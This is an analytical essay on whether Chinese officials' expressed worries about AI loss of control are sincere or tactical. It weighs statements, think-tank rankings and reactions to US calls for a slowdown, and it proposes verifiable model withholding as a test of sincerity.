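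Some observers think Chinese leaders are increasingly worried about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that favors international limits on AI, quotes official statements going back to 2023. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was more cautious, saying that safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials have not made up their minds about it.

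Chinese experts' statements to their own officials are better evidence than diplomatic statements. On September 30, 2026, the scientist Zeng Yi wrote in Study Times, a newspaper for party cadres, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, but he does not set policy, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that his company is aiming for superintelligence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The ranking suggests limited concern, but it also looks honest, because an institution trying to scare Americans into slowing down would have ranked the risk higher.

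Skeptics consider the policy tactical. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarizes their view that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and military talks, and will use AI talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. Because China is behind, it would benefit from slowing the leader and gives up little by restraining itself.

The tactical reading does not fully explain Beijing's behavior in September 2026. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, a government that only wanted to hold the Americans back should have been pleased. Instead, the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". The next day the same spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according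 to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Schaefer argues that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A skeptic could answer that Beijing rejected the proposal because it expected a slowdown to keep China in second place.

Both sides may be partly right, because a government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want to use it to dominate its rivals. Proof that China cares about AI safety would therefore not show what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

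Beijing could best show that its concern about AI safety is sincere rather than tactical by withholding a Chinese model that would have closed the gap with the United States, because the model had failed a test for loss of control. The ban would have to cover domestic and government use. Foreign evaluators would also have to be able to repeat the test, to check that Beijing wasn't stopping the model for political reasons. Suppose an American analyst thinks Beijing is equally likely to be sincere or tactical, and that 40 percent of sincere governments but only 4 percent of tactical ones would do this. Seeing Beijing do it would raise the analyst's estimate that it is sincere from 50 to 91 percent.

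Beijing may never face that choice in public. Its support for safety rules would be tested more slowly if Chinese companies caught up with American ones. If Beijing had supported the rules only to restrain American companies, it would then want to loosen them. Washington could compare the rules for Chinese developers before and after they caught up, and check whether evaluators still had access to the newest models.
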